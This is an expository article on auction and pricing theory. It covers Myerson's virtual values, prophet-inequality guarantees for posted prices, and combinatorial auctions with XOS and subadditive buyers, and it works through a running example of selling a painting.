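Suppose the owner wants to maximize revenue and faces only the painting's first buyer, who values it at 6 or 10 with equal probability. A price of 10 earns 5 on average, and a price of 6 earns 6. Lowering the price from 10 to 6 raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 1 but adds only 1 to average revenue, or 2 per added sale. The gain per added sale is only 2 because the owner collects 6 when the buyer's valuation is 6 but gives up 4 when it is 10.

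For a valuation with a smooth distribution, let F(v) be the probability that it is below v, and f(v) its density. The revenue that a slightly lower price adds, per added sale, is the virtual value

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The subtracted term is the revenue lost on buyers who would have paid more. If the valuation is uniform on [0, 1], then φ(v) = v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1. This is negative when v is below 1/2, so cutting the price below 1/2 lowers the seller's expected revenue.

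Adding up these gains while the price falls from its highest possible level to p gives the whole revenue at p:

p · (1 − F(p)) = ∫ φ(v) f(v) dv, over all v ≥ p.

The average virtual value of the people who buy at a given price therefore equals that price. If valuations are uniform between 0 and 1 and the price is 1/2, the buyers' virtual values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they average 1/2.

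Roger Myerson extended this to auctions in 1981. He showed that if a method of sale makes honest reporting each buyer's best policy, its expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the buyer who gets the item, counting 0 when the seller keeps it. For any fixed reports from the other buyers, honesty is a buyer's best policy only if the buyer wins above some critical valuation and pays that amount. The buyer therefore faces a price set by the others' reports, so the single-buyer formula applies.

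Revenue is therefore highest when the item goes to the bidder with the largest virtual value, provided that value isn't negative. *Tight Approximation Ratio of Anonymous Pricing* (Jin, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting auction. The seller collects bids, converts each into a virtual value, picks the highest, and charges the winner the lowest bid that would still have won. This works as stated if the distribution is regular, meaning that virtual values rise with valuations.

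When buyers' valuations have the same regular distribution, the highest bidder has the highest virtual value, so Myerson's auction is a second-price auction with a reserve, a minimum price below which the seller keeps the item. For uniform valuations on [0, 1], the reserve is 1/2. When the distributions differ, a lower bidder can win. If one buyer's valuation is uniform on [0, 1] and another's on [0, 2], their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2, so the second must outbid the first by more than 1/2 to win.

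### Applying the inequality to virtual values

The seller can now play the gambler's game with virtual values, counting negative ones as 0. The virtual values are independent because the valuations are. The prophet in this game always takes the largest virtual value, so the prophet's average reward is the revenue of Myerson's auction. A gambler who sets the threshold at half of that revenue gets at least half of it on average.

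The seller can apply the threshold t without seeing virtual values. If a buyer's distribution is regular, the buyer's virtual value reaches t exactly when the valuation reaches a certain level, so the seller offers that level as the price. By Myerson's theorem, the seller's average revenue equals the gambler's average reward, which is at least half the revenue of the best auction. Because the threshold is the same for all buyers, two buyers get the same price if their distributions are the same, but usually not otherwise.

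For the buyers with valuations uniform on [0, 1] and [0, 2], the optimal auction earns 0.646 on average. Half of that is 0.323, and each buyer's price is the valuation at which their virtual value equals 0.323. This gives a price of 0.66 for the buyer with the lower range and 1.16 for the other. On average, these prices earn 0.546, or 85 percent of the optimal revenue, if the buyer with the lower range comes first, and 0.617, or 96 percent, if the other does.

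For the painting, the virtual values are 2 or 10 for the first buyer, 12 when the second buyer's valuation is 12, and 20 when the third buyer's is 20. The largest of them averages

0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 11.2,

which is the most that any auction can earn. The threshold is 5.6, so the owner can ask 10, 12 and 20 of the three buyers in turn, which earns 9. If the owner meets them in reverse order and asks 20, 12 and finally 6, the revenue is 11.2, the same as the best auction's.

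The simplest case for comparing methods of sale is two buyers with valuations uniform on [0, 1].

| Method of sale | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Myerson's auction (reserve 1/2) | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| Price of 5/8 for the first buyer, then 1/2 | 0.391 | 0.539 |
| One price of 0.577 | 0.385 | 0.526 |
| One price of 0.604, from half the mean virtual value | 0.384 | 0.509 |
| Second-price auction without a reserve | 0.333 | 0.667 |
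| One price of 1/3, from half the mean valuation | 0.296 | 0.593 |

The first figure, 5/12, is the average of 2V − 1, with negative values counted as zero, where V is the higher valuation. Backward induction gives the second row. The last buyer should face a price of 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. The price p for the first buyer then maximizes p(1 − p) + p/4, so p is 5/8 and the revenue is 25/64. A single price p for both buyers earns p(1 − p²), which is highest at p = 1/√3, or about 0.577. The guaranteed rule uses half of 5/12, or 5/24, as its threshold. Solving 2v − 1 = 5/24 gives a price of 29/48, or about 0.604.

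All three revenue-oriented price rules earn at least 92 percent of the optimum, far above the guaranteed half. They also earn more than the auction without a reserve, because with only two bidders the second-highest bid is often low. With ten such buyers, the reserve hardly matters, and the auction earns 0.818 with or without it. The best changing prices earn 0.741, and the best single price earns 0.715.

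For uniform valuations, the best changing prices follow the recursion behind the ten-value thresholds. With ten buyers, a seller maximizing welfare asks the first for 0.850 and the last for nothing. A seller maximizing revenue asks the first for 0.861, the second for 0.850, and so on, down to 0.5 for the last. At each step, the revenue-maximizing price equals the welfare-maximizing price with one more buyer still to come.

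### Irregular distributions

Virtual values don't always rise with valuations. Dütting, Fischer and Klimm (2016), in *Revenue Gaps for Static and Dynamic Posted Pricing of Homogeneous Goods*, give an example with two groups of buyers. Four fifths of the buyers have valuations uniform between 0 and 4, and the rest have valuations uniform between 4 and 10. The virtual value is 2v − 5 below 4 and 2v − 10 above it, so it drops from 3 to −2 at a valuation of 4. A gambler with a threshold of 2 would want to sell to buyers with valuations between 3.5 and 4 or above 6 but not to those in between, which no price can do.

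Myerson's remedy, called ironing, replaces the virtual values across such a dip with a constant. In this example, every valuation between about 3.28 and 5.78 has an ironed virtual value of 1.55. The constant comes from choosing randomly between two prices. A seller who asks 4 sells with probability 0.2 and earns 0.80 on average. Asking 5.78 with probability 0.71 and 3.28 otherwise gives the same probability of sale but earns 0.905 on average.

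A threshold above 1.55 then becomes a price above 5.78, and a threshold below 1.55 becomes a price below 3.28. If the threshold is exactly 1.55, every valuation between 3.28 and 5.78 ties with it. The seller can accept these ties by asking 3.28, refuse them by asking 5.78, or choose between the two prices at random, as the gambler does with a coin. The half-mean threshold guarantees half whether the gambler takes or refuses ties, so a seller who uses it never needs a random price. The guarantee of one half therefore holds for irregular distributions too. According to *Tight Revenue Gaps among Multi-Unit Mechanisms* (2021), irregularity doesn't change the worst-case gap between the best auction and personal prices in any of the standard settings.

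The painting's buyers are also irregular in this sense, because their valuations can take only a few values. The first buyer's virtual value of 2 is ironed and applies to every valuation from 6 up to just below 10.

### From prices back to stopping rules

Any threshold rule for the gambler thus gives prices with the same guarantee. Correa, Foncea and colleagues (2019) proved the converse in *From pricing to prophets, and back!*. They turn any method for setting prices into a rule for the gambler, who then secures the same fraction of the prophet's reward as the seller does of the best auction's revenue.

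To do this, they need imaginary buyers whose virtual values have the same distributions as the gambler's values, and they show that such buyers always exist. If the possible amounts of a value are ranked from lowest to highest, the imaginary valuation at each rank is the average of the amounts at that rank or above. For a value uniform on [0, 1], the average of everything above v is (1 + v)/2, so the imaginary valuation is uniform on [1/2, 1]. Its virtual value is then uniform on [0, 1], like the gambler's value. The gambler uses the pricing method to find the price for this buyer, converts that price into a virtual value, and uses the result as the threshold.

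The construction turns hard instances for the gambler into hard instances for the seller. Take a sure 1 followed by a long shot that pays 100 with probability 1/100. The sure 1 becomes a buyer who always values the item at 1. The long shot becomes a buyer whose valuation is at least x with probability 1/x, for every x from 1 to 100. Any price in that range earns 1 on average from the second buyer, so a seller who must deal with the sure buyer first earns 1 on average. The best auction earns 1.99 on average, because it can in effect offer the item to the second buyer for 100 and, if refused, sell it to the first for 1. Replacing 100 with larger numbers brings the seller's share of the optimal revenue arbitrarily close to half, so no prices can guarantee more than half when the order is fixed.

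The same translation also lowered the limit on what prices can guarantee a seller who chooses the order of the buyers. For a decade, the best known limit had been 0.798 of the optimal revenue. Correa and colleagues lowered it to 0.745 by translating Hill and Kertz's instances for identical distributions. The imaginary buyers are also always regular, so irregular distributions don't reduce the worst-case guarantee of personal prices.

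### When the seller picks the order or the buyers are alike

A seller who approaches the buyers in a chosen order can secure 1 − 1/e, or 0.632, of the optimal revenue with a simple rule from 2010. The survey by Correa and colleagues gives a short proof for stopping rules, which works for regular buyers as follows. Let qi be the probability that the best auction sells to buyer i, and let pi be the price that buyer i would accept with probability qi. The auction earns at most qi · pi from buyer i on average, since no way of selling to that buyer with probability qi earns more. The seller offers these prices from the highest to the lowest, and earns

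c1·q1·p1 + c2·q2·p2 + ... + cn·qn·pn,

where ci is the probability that the item is still unsold when buyer i's turn comes. Both ci and pi fall along the sequence, so the high prices meet the high chances. If the qi add up to 1, the sum is therefore at least the average of the ci, weighted by qi, times the auction's revenue. That weighted average is the total probability of a sale,

1 − (1 − q1)(1 − q2)...(1 − qn),

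which is at least 1 − 1/e. If the auction sometimes keeps the item, the seller can count this as a final sale at a price of 0, and the proof still works. For the two uniform buyers, each wins with probability 3/8 and gets a price of 5/8, which earns 0.381.

Peng and Tang's much higher guarantee also applies to posted prices, so a seller who chooses the order of the buyers can secure 0.74500001 of the optimal revenue. With identical buyers, the seller can secure 0.745 of that revenue in any order by setting prices that depend on how many buyers remain.

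A single price for identical buyers is a fixed threshold on virtual values, as *Posted Pricing and Competition in Large Markets* (2025) notes, so results about fixed thresholds apply directly. *Pricing Public Goods for Private Sale* (2013) uses this to show that one price secures half of the optimal revenue. Dütting and colleagues found the exact guarantee for every number of buyers n. It is

1/(2 − 1/n) in general, and 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n for regular distributions.

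For two buyers, these are 0.667 and 0.75, and for many buyers they approach 0.5 and 0.632. The difference corresponds to whether the gambler can flip a coin to decide on a value equal to the threshold. Irregular buyers can have virtual values tied at the threshold, and a single price must accept or refuse all such ties.

Suppose ten buyers each value an item at 10 with probability 1/100 and at 1 otherwise. A seller who charges everyone 1 earns 1, and one who charges everyone 10 earns 0.96 on average. Asking the first nine buyers for 10 and the last for 1 earns 1.78 on average. Dütting and colleagues conclude that a fixed price is nearly as good as changing prices when the population is homogeneous and there are many buyers and many units for sale, but that changing prices can earn up to twice as much when the population is mixed.

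For a single item, the loss from a fixed price depends on how common very high valuations are. *Optimal Pricing For MHR and λ-Regular Distributions* (2018) considers identical buyers with a monotone hazard rate, meaning that as the price rises, each further small increase drives away the same or a larger share of the remaining buyers. Uniform and exponential valuations have this property. One price then earns a share of the optimal revenue that tends to 1 as the number of buyers grows, although slowly. The loss does not disappear for a heavier-tailed distribution in which a valuation exceeds v with probability 1/v². Dütting and colleagues quote a 2008 result that, for a large number n of buyers, the best auction earns about 0.89√n, changing prices earn 0.71√n (80 percent of the optimum) and one price earns 0.64√n (72 percent).

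### One price for different buyers

Charging different people different prices may be impractical, unpopular or illegal. If the buyers' distributions differ and the seller must post one price for all, the guaranteed share of the optimal revenue falls. Jin and colleagues proved that the best single price earns at least 1/2.62, or 0.38, of the optimal revenue when all the distributions are regular, and that no larger share can be guaranteed. In *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing*, Alaei, Hartline and colleagues (2015) had earlier proved a guarantee of 1/e, or 0.368. They compared the revenue from a single price with the ex-ante relaxation, an upper bound on revenue found by requiring only that the seller make at most one sale on average.

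Without regularity, the best single price may earn only 1/n of the optimum. Suppose three buyers value the item at 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 with probabilities 1/100, 1/10,000 and 1/1,000,000 respectively, and at 0 otherwise. A seller who offers each buyer a price equal to their possible nonzero valuation, starting with the highest, earns nearly 3 on average. Any single price earns at most about 1.01 on average, because a price low enough for the first buyer collects almost nothing from the others.

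Regularity rules out such extreme buyers. The seller's average revenue from a regular buyer is a concave function of the probability of sale, so it can't fall steeply as soon as the price drops below the best one. If a price of 100 sells to a regular buyer with probability 1/100, a price of 10 must sell with probability at least 9 percent. The buyer who values the item at either 100 or nothing would still buy only 1 percent of the time. A moderate price therefore has a fair chance of selling to any regular buyer.

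Part of the loss comes from giving up the auction, and part from treating all buyers alike. *Tight Revenue Gaps among Simple Mechanisms* (Jin, Lu and colleagues, 2018) separates the two for regular buyers. A single price guarantees 0.61 of the revenue from a second-price auction with a common reserve, but only 0.38 of the revenue from personal prices. These ratios suggest that a seller can gain more from personal prices than from an auction with a common reserve. In the worst case for a single price, personal prices earn as much as Myerson's auction.

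| Buyers | Prices | Guaranteed share of the optimal revenue | Limit on any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different, in a fixed order | personal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Different, in random order | personal | 0.688 | 0.7235 |
| Different, in an order the seller picks | personal | 0.74500001 | 0.74544 |
| Identical | changing over time | 0.74544 | 0.74544 |
| Identical and regular | one for all | 0.632 | 0.632 |
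| Identical | one for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Different and regular | one for all | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| Different | one for all | 1/n | 1/n |

The limits apply to any number of buyers. In the third and fourth rows, the seller must know the distributions well, and in the first three, the seller must be free to charge some buyers more than others.

### Auctions and fixed prices in practice

Fixed prices spread long before anyone proved these guarantees. Dütting and colleagues describe how Alexander Turney Stewart opened a dry goods store in New York in the 1820s and sold at fixed prices instead of haggling. Rivals expected Stewart to go bankrupt within a week, but the store became the largest department store in the world. The paper also cites a 2012 estimate that about half of US consumer spending goes to goods and services with fixed prices. Vehicles and housing are notable exceptions.

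Online sales have shifted away from auctions towards posted prices. In a 2019 paper on pricing, Correa and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Einav, Farronato, Levin and Sundaresan for this shift, and suggest that sellers prefer posted prices because they are much simpler than optimal auctions and still efficient enough.

The shift in sellers' habits fits the theory but doesn't test it. The inequality compares two ways of selling the same item to the same buyers, whereas the shift may also reflect different goods, more buyers or less patience for waiting until an auction ends. A seller with many copies of one product can compare the two formats directly by assigning some copies to each at random and measuring the average revenue per copy, counting unsold copies as zero.

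Economists have often cited Myerson's theorem to explain why auctions with a reserve, such as eBay's, are so common. Alaei and colleagues object that this explanation applies only when buyers look identical to the seller, whereas eBay's buyers have public bidding histories and reputations. The optimal auction would treat these buyers differently, but sellers rarely do. They instead explain the practice by showing that a common reserve or a single buy-it-now price always earns at least a constant share of the optimum. This argument is theoretical, and a guarantee of 0.368 of the optimum is too weak to show that a particular seller's choice is a good one.

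Changing prices has been very profitable in some industries. After the United States deregulated airlines in 1978, established carriers began to adjust fares to the number of seats left and the time until departure. Customers can resent this. Dütting and colleagues cite research in which the prices other customers pay have a major effect on satisfaction, as well as the public reaction to Uber's surge prices on New Year's Eve 2014. Customers who feel cheated may not come back, and the revenue comparisons above don't account for those lost future sales because they cover only a single sale.

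### Costs, competing sellers and buyers who wait

The benchmark auction is assumed to cost nothing to run. In a real auction, the seller has to gather the buyers, or at least their bids. Jin and colleagues add that buyers must also reveal their private valuations, which they don't have to do when offered a take-it-or-leave-it price. If two buyers have valuations uniform between $0 and $1,000, the best auction earns $417 on average and the best posted prices earn $391, so the auction is worth holding only if it costs less than $26 more to run. An auction can also lose its advantage by driving buyers away. With three buyers instead of two, posted prices earn $483, so a seller who can attract a third buyer by avoiding an auction earns more by doing so.

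A competing seller caps buyers' valuations, because no one will pay more than the rival's price for an equally good item. Suppose the two buyers' valuations are uniform on [0, 1] and a rival sells the same item at 0.55. The first buyer will never pay 5/8, so a seller who keeps the old prices of 5/8 and 1/2 earns only 0.25 on average. Asking the first buyer for just under 0.55 and the second for 1/2 earns about 0.385, nearly as much as without the rival. If the seller doesn't know the rival's price, the buyers' valuations are dependent because the same unknown price caps them both, and the guarantee of one half no longer applies.

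The theory also assumes that a buyer who refuses a price cannot return. A buyer who expects the price to fall from 5/8 to 1/2 might wait. The seller's loss then depends on who is served first after the price falls. If the first buyer can return and still be served before the second, nobody pays 5/8. The seller in effect offers the item to both buyers at 1/2 and earns 0.375 on average. A constant price of 0.577 gives buyers no reason to wait and earns more, 0.385.

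If the first buyer must instead stand behind the second, waiting is risky because the second buyer takes the item half the time. The first buyer therefore waits only with a valuation below 3/4. The seller then earns 0.406, more than the 0.391 earned when buyers never return, because the first buyer may come back after the second has refused. A seller who lowers prices over time should therefore serve new buyers before returning ones. A seller who can't control the order, as in an online shop where anyone can check the price every day, has a stronger reason to keep the price constant.

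## Selling several different items at posted prices

Suppose the painting's owner is also selling a drawing. The amount a buyer would pay for the drawing may depend on whether they also get the painting. Economists call such a sale a combinatorial auction, even if the seller posts prices instead of taking bids.

Each buyer's valuation is now a function v that gives the most the buyer would pay for each bundle (set of items). Adding an item to a bundle never lowers its value, and the empty bundle is worth 0. The seller knows the distribution of each buyer's valuation, and different buyers' valuations are independent. Before anyone arrives, the seller posts a price for each item, the same for every buyer. The buyers then arrive one at a time, and each buys the bundle of remaining items with the largest value minus total price. The prophet sees all the valuations in advance and divides the items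 among the buyers to maximize total welfare.

### Kinds of valuation

| Buyer | Painting | Drawing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorator with one empty wall | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Collector | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Buyer who wants only the pair | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The decorator is *unit-demand*, which means that a bundle is worth only as much as its best item.

The collector's valuation is *submodular*, which means that an item adds less value the more the buyer already has. The drawing adds 4 if the collector has nothing and 2 if the collector already has the painting.

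The collector's valuation is also *XOS*, or fractionally subadditive. An additive valuation gives each item an amount and values a set at the sum of its items' amounts. An XOS valuation gives each set the largest value it has under several additive valuations. The collector has two of these, one with 12 for the painting and 2 for the drawing, and the other with 10 for the painting and 4 for the drawing. The first gives the larger value for the painting alone, the second gives the larger value for the drawing alone, and both give 14 for the pair.

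Finally, the collector's valuation is *subadditive*, which means v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T) for all bundles S and T. Here, 14 is less than 12 + 4.

With two items, the submodular, XOS and subadditive conditions all mean that the pair is worth at most the sum of its parts. They differ once there is a third item. Suppose a buyer has room for two small prints worth 1 each or for one map worth 1, but not for both. This valuation is XOS but not submodular, because adding one print to the map adds no value, while adding the second print then adds 1. Now suppose any one or two of three items are worth 1 and all three are worth 2. This valuation is subadditive but not XOS. To be XOS, it would need a list of item values that add up to 2 for all three items and to at most 1 for any pair. No such list exists, because the three pairs together count every item twice, so their totals add up to 4 and at least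 one pair must exceed 1.

Every unit-demand valuation is submodular, every submodular one is XOS, and every XOS one is subadditive. A buyer who values two items only as a pair is outside all four classes, because the items are complements for that buyer.

### Prices at half of each item's contribution

A price should be high enough to keep an early buyer with little use for an item from taking it, but low enough that a later buyer who values it highly will still pay. Feldman, Gravin and Lucier (2014), in *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices*, balance these aims for XOS buyers. When the prophet gives a buyer a bundle, the additive list that attains the bundle's value divides that value among the items. The amount for item j is its contribution cj, which is 0 if nobody gets the item. The price is half the average contribution:

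pj = E[cj]/2.

With one item, this is half of E[max Xi]. With several, the prices add up to half of the prophet's average welfare.

Suppose the owner expects the decorator and a collector who is interested only half the time, and who otherwise values everything at 0.

| Collector | Prophet's allocation | Painting contributes | Drawing contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| interested | painting to collector, drawing to decorator | 12 | 4 |
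| not interested | painting to decorator | 6 | 0 |
| Average | | 9 | 2 |
| Price | | 4.5 | 1 |

The prophet's welfare averages 11. If the decorator arrives first, the decorator would gain 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 from the painting and 4 − 1 = 3 from the drawing, and so buys the drawing. The collector then buys the painting if interested. Average welfare is 4 + 1/2 × 12 = 10. If both items were free, the decorator would take the painting, and welfare would average 8.

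If the collector arrives first and is interested, the collector gains 14 − 5.5 = 8.5 from buying both items and 7.5 from buying only the painting. The collector therefore buys both, and the decorator gets nothing. In this order, welfare is 14 half the time and 4 otherwise, for an average of 9. Average welfare is well above the guaranteed 5.5 in both orders.

### Why these prices secure half

The proof again splits welfare into revenue and the buyers' gains. Let qj be the probability that item j sells. Expected revenue is the sum of qj · pj over all items.

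To bound the gains, consider buyer i on arrival, and imagine drawing fresh valuations for everyone else. Let B be the bundle that the prophet would give buyer i in this imaginary sale. Some items in B may be gone, but the buyer could still buy any of the rest. Because the valuation is XOS, the remaining part of B is worth at least the sum of its items' contributions. Buyer i's gain is therefore at least

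the sum of max(cj − pj, 0) over the items j in B that are still available.

Which items are available depends only on the earlier buyers, so it is independent of buyer i's valuation and of the imaginary sale. Item j is available with probability at least 1 − qj. Over all the buyers, the imaginary sales allocate each item at most once on average, with the same average contribution as in the real optimum. The total gain from item j is therefore at least

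(1 − qj)(E[cj] − pj) = (1 − qj) · pj,

since pj is half of E[cj]. Adding the revenue qj · pj gives pj for each item, whatever qj is. The sum of the prices is half of the prophet's average.

When the decorator arrives first, the drawing always sells and the painting sells half the time. Revenue averages 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, and the proof gives a gain of at least 1/2 × 4.5 = 2.25, so the two total at least 5.5. The actual gain is higher, at 6.75, mostly because the proof leaves out the gain from the drawing.

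The proof works for any order of arrival. Feldman and colleagues extend it to the case where an opponent chooses each buyer after seeing the earlier buyers' valuations and purchases.

It also works however buyers break ties, because a buyer who is indifferent between two bundles gains the same from either. Suppose one buyer would pay 1 for either item but wants only one, and the next would pay 1 for the painting and nothing for the drawing. Each item contributes 1 to the best allocation, so both prices are 1/2. If the first buyer takes the painting, the second gets nothing, and welfare is 1 instead of 2. Unlucky tie-breaking can thus lose half of the best possible welfare, but no more. Here the owner can prevent this loss by asking slightly more for the painting. Feldman and colleagues show that if every price is within δ of its proper level, the guarantee falls by at most δ times the number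 of items. Raising one price by 0.01 therefore lowers the guarantee by at most 0.02 here.

### Subadditive buyers

The argument fails for subadditive buyers because the items left in a bundle can be worth less than the sum of their contributions to it. For example, a buyer might value any one or two items at 1 and all three at 2. If a random item has already been sold, each item remains with probability 2/3, but the bundle's value has fallen by half. An XOS buyer would keep at least two thirds of the value on average.

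The loss grows with the number of items. For example, 1,023 items can be arranged in overlapping groups of 512 so that covering all of them takes ten groups. If a bundle is worth the smallest number of groups that cover it, the whole collection is worth 10. A group chosen at random contains each item with probability just over 1/2 but is worth only 1.

The seller could replace each subadditive valuation with an XOS valuation that never exceeds it. *Single-Sample Prophet Inequalities* (Chawla and Dang, 2026) shows that this divides any guarantee for XOS buyers by at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of items. With 1,000 items, a guarantee of one half becomes about 0.067. The loss is of order log m, and balanced prices can't improve on that order.

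Dütting, Kesselheim and Lucier (2020), in *An O(log log m) Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*, reduced the loss to order log log m with higher prices. Balanced prices are low enough for buyers to afford nearly everything, but a small bundle may already have most of the value. Suppose a buyer aims for a random bundle that includes each item with probability at most q, and an opponent independently removes a random set under the same limit. Let f(q) be the highest average value of a random bundle under this limit. An item is in both sets with probability at most q², so by subadditivity the buyer keeps at least

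f(q) − f(q²).

Let q be 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each the square of the one before. The differences add up to f(1/2) minus a negligible last term, which is about half of the full bundle's value. At least one level of q therefore has a difference at least as large as the average. Five levels are enough for 1,000 items and six for a million, so the share lost grows very slowly with the number of items.

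This gives each item a fixed price, the same for all buyers, which the seller can compute in polynomial time. Dütting and colleagues also showed that using the same probability q for every item can't remove the log log m factor, and they conjectured that unequal probabilities would.

### A constant share, but without item prices

*A Constant Factor Prophet Inequality for Online Combinatorial Auctions* (Correa and Cristi, 2023) gives a rule that guarantees one sixth of the prophet's welfare for subadditive buyers, however many items there are. Before the sale, the rule draws an imaginary valuation for each buyer and converts it into random scores, one per item. The highest imaginary score on each item becomes its threshold. Each real buyer also gets random scores on arrival, and receives every remaining item whose score beats its threshold. With a single item and the value itself as the score,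 this is the one-sample rule.

The one sixth is the product of one half and one third. Because the real and imaginary scores have the same distribution, the set of items on which the highest real score is at most the threshold has the same distribution as the set on which it is at least the threshold. Together the two sets cover all the items, so by subadditivity a buyer who receives only the part of a bundle in one of them keeps at least half of its value on average. The analysis can then require the buyer's scores to beat two independent sets of highest scores. If the buyer's scores imitate a third such set, the three are interchangeable, and the buyer wins at least a third of the bundle's value.

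But each buyer's scores must resemble the highest scores, which depend on everyone's scores. Correa and Cristi used a fixed-point theorem to prove that consistent scores exist, but gave no efficient way to find them. *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations* (MacRury, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) provides an efficient method. It simulates the bundles that rivals might request and gives an item one point more than the highest score it gets in any of the simulated overlaps, so contested items score higher. The guarantee can be made as close as desired to 1/6, or to 11/60 when buyers have identical distributions.

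Two further results in November 2026 narrowed the range for the best possible constant. *The Optimal Competitive Ratio for Subadditive Online Combinatorial Auctions is Less Than 1/2* (Cristi and Zhang, 2026) reports an efficient rule by Kroll and others whose guarantee comes as close to 1/4 as desired, and proves that no rule can guarantee one half for four or more buyers. In its example, three buyers can make full use of 2,593 items only if they agree on how to divide them, and nobody knows which division suits all three until the third arrives. A fourth buyer has a small chance of wanting nearly all the items. Unless the rule has guessed the division, it either gives someone a useless item or leaves the fourth buyer a bundle with a slightly lower value. This example puts the ratio only about 0.000014 below one half, but a larger construction lowers the limit to 0.444.

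For three buyers, one half is still possible. The seller tosses a coin to choose one of the first two buyers and skips the other. The chosen buyer gets the bundle that maximizes that buyer's value plus the third buyer's average value f for the rest. Suppose the best division between the first two buyers alone is S and T. The two possible choices are together worth at least

v1(S) + f(T) + v2(T) + f(S) ≥ v1(S) + v2(T) + f(all items),

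and the right-hand side is at least the prophet's average. The coin picks each choice half the time.

| Work | Buyers | Share secured | What the seller can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | XOS | 1/2 | one fixed price per item |
| Dütting and colleagues | subadditive | order 1/log log m | one fixed price per item |
| Correa and Cristi | subadditive | 1/6 | proof that a rule exists |
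| MacRury and colleagues | subadditive | nearly 1/6 | a computable rule that assigns bundles |
| Kroll and others | subadditive | nearly 1/4 | a computable rule that assigns bundles |

The rules that assign bundles need to see each buyer's valuation on arrival, and a buyer may have reason to misreport it. Correa and Cristi point out that the best rule found by backward induction can always be carried out with prices. The price of a bundle is the amount by which selling it would reduce the average welfare from later buyers. If the decorator comes first, the collector is later worth 7 on average with both items, 6 with only the painting and 2 with only the drawing. The decorator's prices are therefore 5 for the painting, 1 for the drawing and 7 for both, and the decorator again buys the drawing. But with twenty items, the seller would need more than a million prices for each buyer, and they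 would depend on which items are left. MacRury and colleagues describe it as still an open problem whether fixed prices for individual items can guarantee a constant share.

### Buyers who want whole bundles

Item prices can do badly when items are complements. Suppose one buyer would pay 1.01 for any one of ten items, and another would pay 10 for all ten together and nothing for fewer. If some item costs 1.01 or less, the first buyer may take it before the second arrives, and the second then buys nothing. If every item costs more than 1.01, the set costs more than 10.1 and nobody buys anything. Welfare is 1.01 in the first case and 0 in the second, although the best allocation is worth 10.

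*Optimal Item Pricing in Online Combinatorial Auctions* proves that if no buyer wants more than d items, there are item prices that guarantee 1/(d + 1) of the prophet's welfare, and that item prices can't guarantee more. The earlier guarantee, in *Prophet Inequalities Made Easy*, was 1/(4d − 2). When buyers want at most two items, the new guarantee is one third and the earlier one is one sixth.

Even rules that don't use prices can do little better when buyers want pairs of items. Soto and Verdugo place four items in a ring. The first buyer would pay 3 for any two neighbouring items. The second would pay 4 for one particular neighbouring pair, which is equally likely to be any of the four. The third wants two particular items on opposite sides of the ring, and would usually pay nothing for them but very rarely a huge amount, with a mean of 4. The prophet can almost always serve the first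 two buyers, earning 7, and the third buyer's rare high value adds 4 on average, for a total of 11. A rule that sells to the first buyer earns 3 and leaves the right pair for the second only a quarter of the time, so it averages 4. Waiting for the second or the third buyer also earns 4 on average. No rule can therefore guarantee more than 4/11, or 0.364, of the prophet's average.

They also lowered the limit for matchings, where each buyer wants one particular pair of items, from 3/7 to 0.419. The next table compares their limits with the best guarantees known at the time and includes the newer guarantee of 0.344 for matchings.

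| Buyers | Arrival | Guarantee | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valuation over pairs | fixed order | 0.333 | 0.364 |
| Any valuation over pairs | random order | 0.333 | 0.597 |
| Any valuation over pairs, identical distributions | any order | 0.432 | 0.687 |
| One particular pair each | fixed order | 0.344 | 0.419 |
| One particular pair each | random order | 0.474 | 0.671 |

A seller can also price bundles instead of items. *Online Resource Allocation via Static Bundle Pricing* (2025) studies fixed bundle prices for buyers who each want one particular bundle of any size. With m items and B copies of each, the seller secures a share of order 1/m^(1/(B+1)), and no rule can do better than roughly order 1/m^(1/(B+2)). If we ignore the unknown constants, the seller's share with 1,000 items is about 1/32 with one copy of each and about 1/3 with five.

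### Random order of buyers

If buyers arrive in random order, the guarantee for XOS buyers rises from one half to 1 − 1/e, or 0.632. Dütting and colleagues credit this result to a 2018 paper by Ehsani and others. Chen and colleagues were the first to exceed this guarantee for unit-demand buyers, reaching 0.641. Their basic rule assigns each arriving buyer to an item at random, with the probabilities the prophet would use, so each item has its own single-item game in random order. Late in the sale, the rule redirects buyers from sold items to unsold ones, which raises the guarantee to 0.645 when each buyer-item pair contributes very little. Because one buyer may matter much more than the others for an item, the full rule sometimes switches to a method designed for that case. The single-item limit of 0.7235 also applies here.

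### What the seller has to know

Feldman and colleagues compute balanced prices by simulation. The seller repeatedly draws a valuation for each buyer, finds a good allocation, and records each item's contribution to welfare. Each item's price is half its average contribution. If finding the best allocation takes too long, the seller can use an approximate method and secure half of that method's welfare. For submodular buyers, a fast method reaches 1 − 1/e of the optimum, so the prices secure about 0.316 of it.

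The number of simulations can be large. If valuations lie between 0 and 1, Feldman and colleagues prove that

(ln m + ln n + ln(1/ε)) · 4m²/ε²

draws per item are enough to keep the loss below ε, for n buyers. With ten items, 100 buyers and ε = 0.1, this is about 370,000. A computer can make these draws if the seller has a model of the buyers, but no gallery has that many past sales.

As in single-item sales, rare, very high valuations make averages hard to estimate. Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, avoid this problem with prices at which each item sells about half the time. Like the median threshold for one item, such prices secure half of the average contribution without the seller having to estimate it. Earlier work had shown that these prices exist but gave no fast way to find them. Rubinstein and Singla learn random prices by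 simulating the sale on sampled valuations and adjusting each item's price according to how often it sells. For XOS buyers in a known order, they come as close to one half as desired in polynomial time. The number of samples they need from each buyer's distribution grows only with log log m, where m is the number of items.

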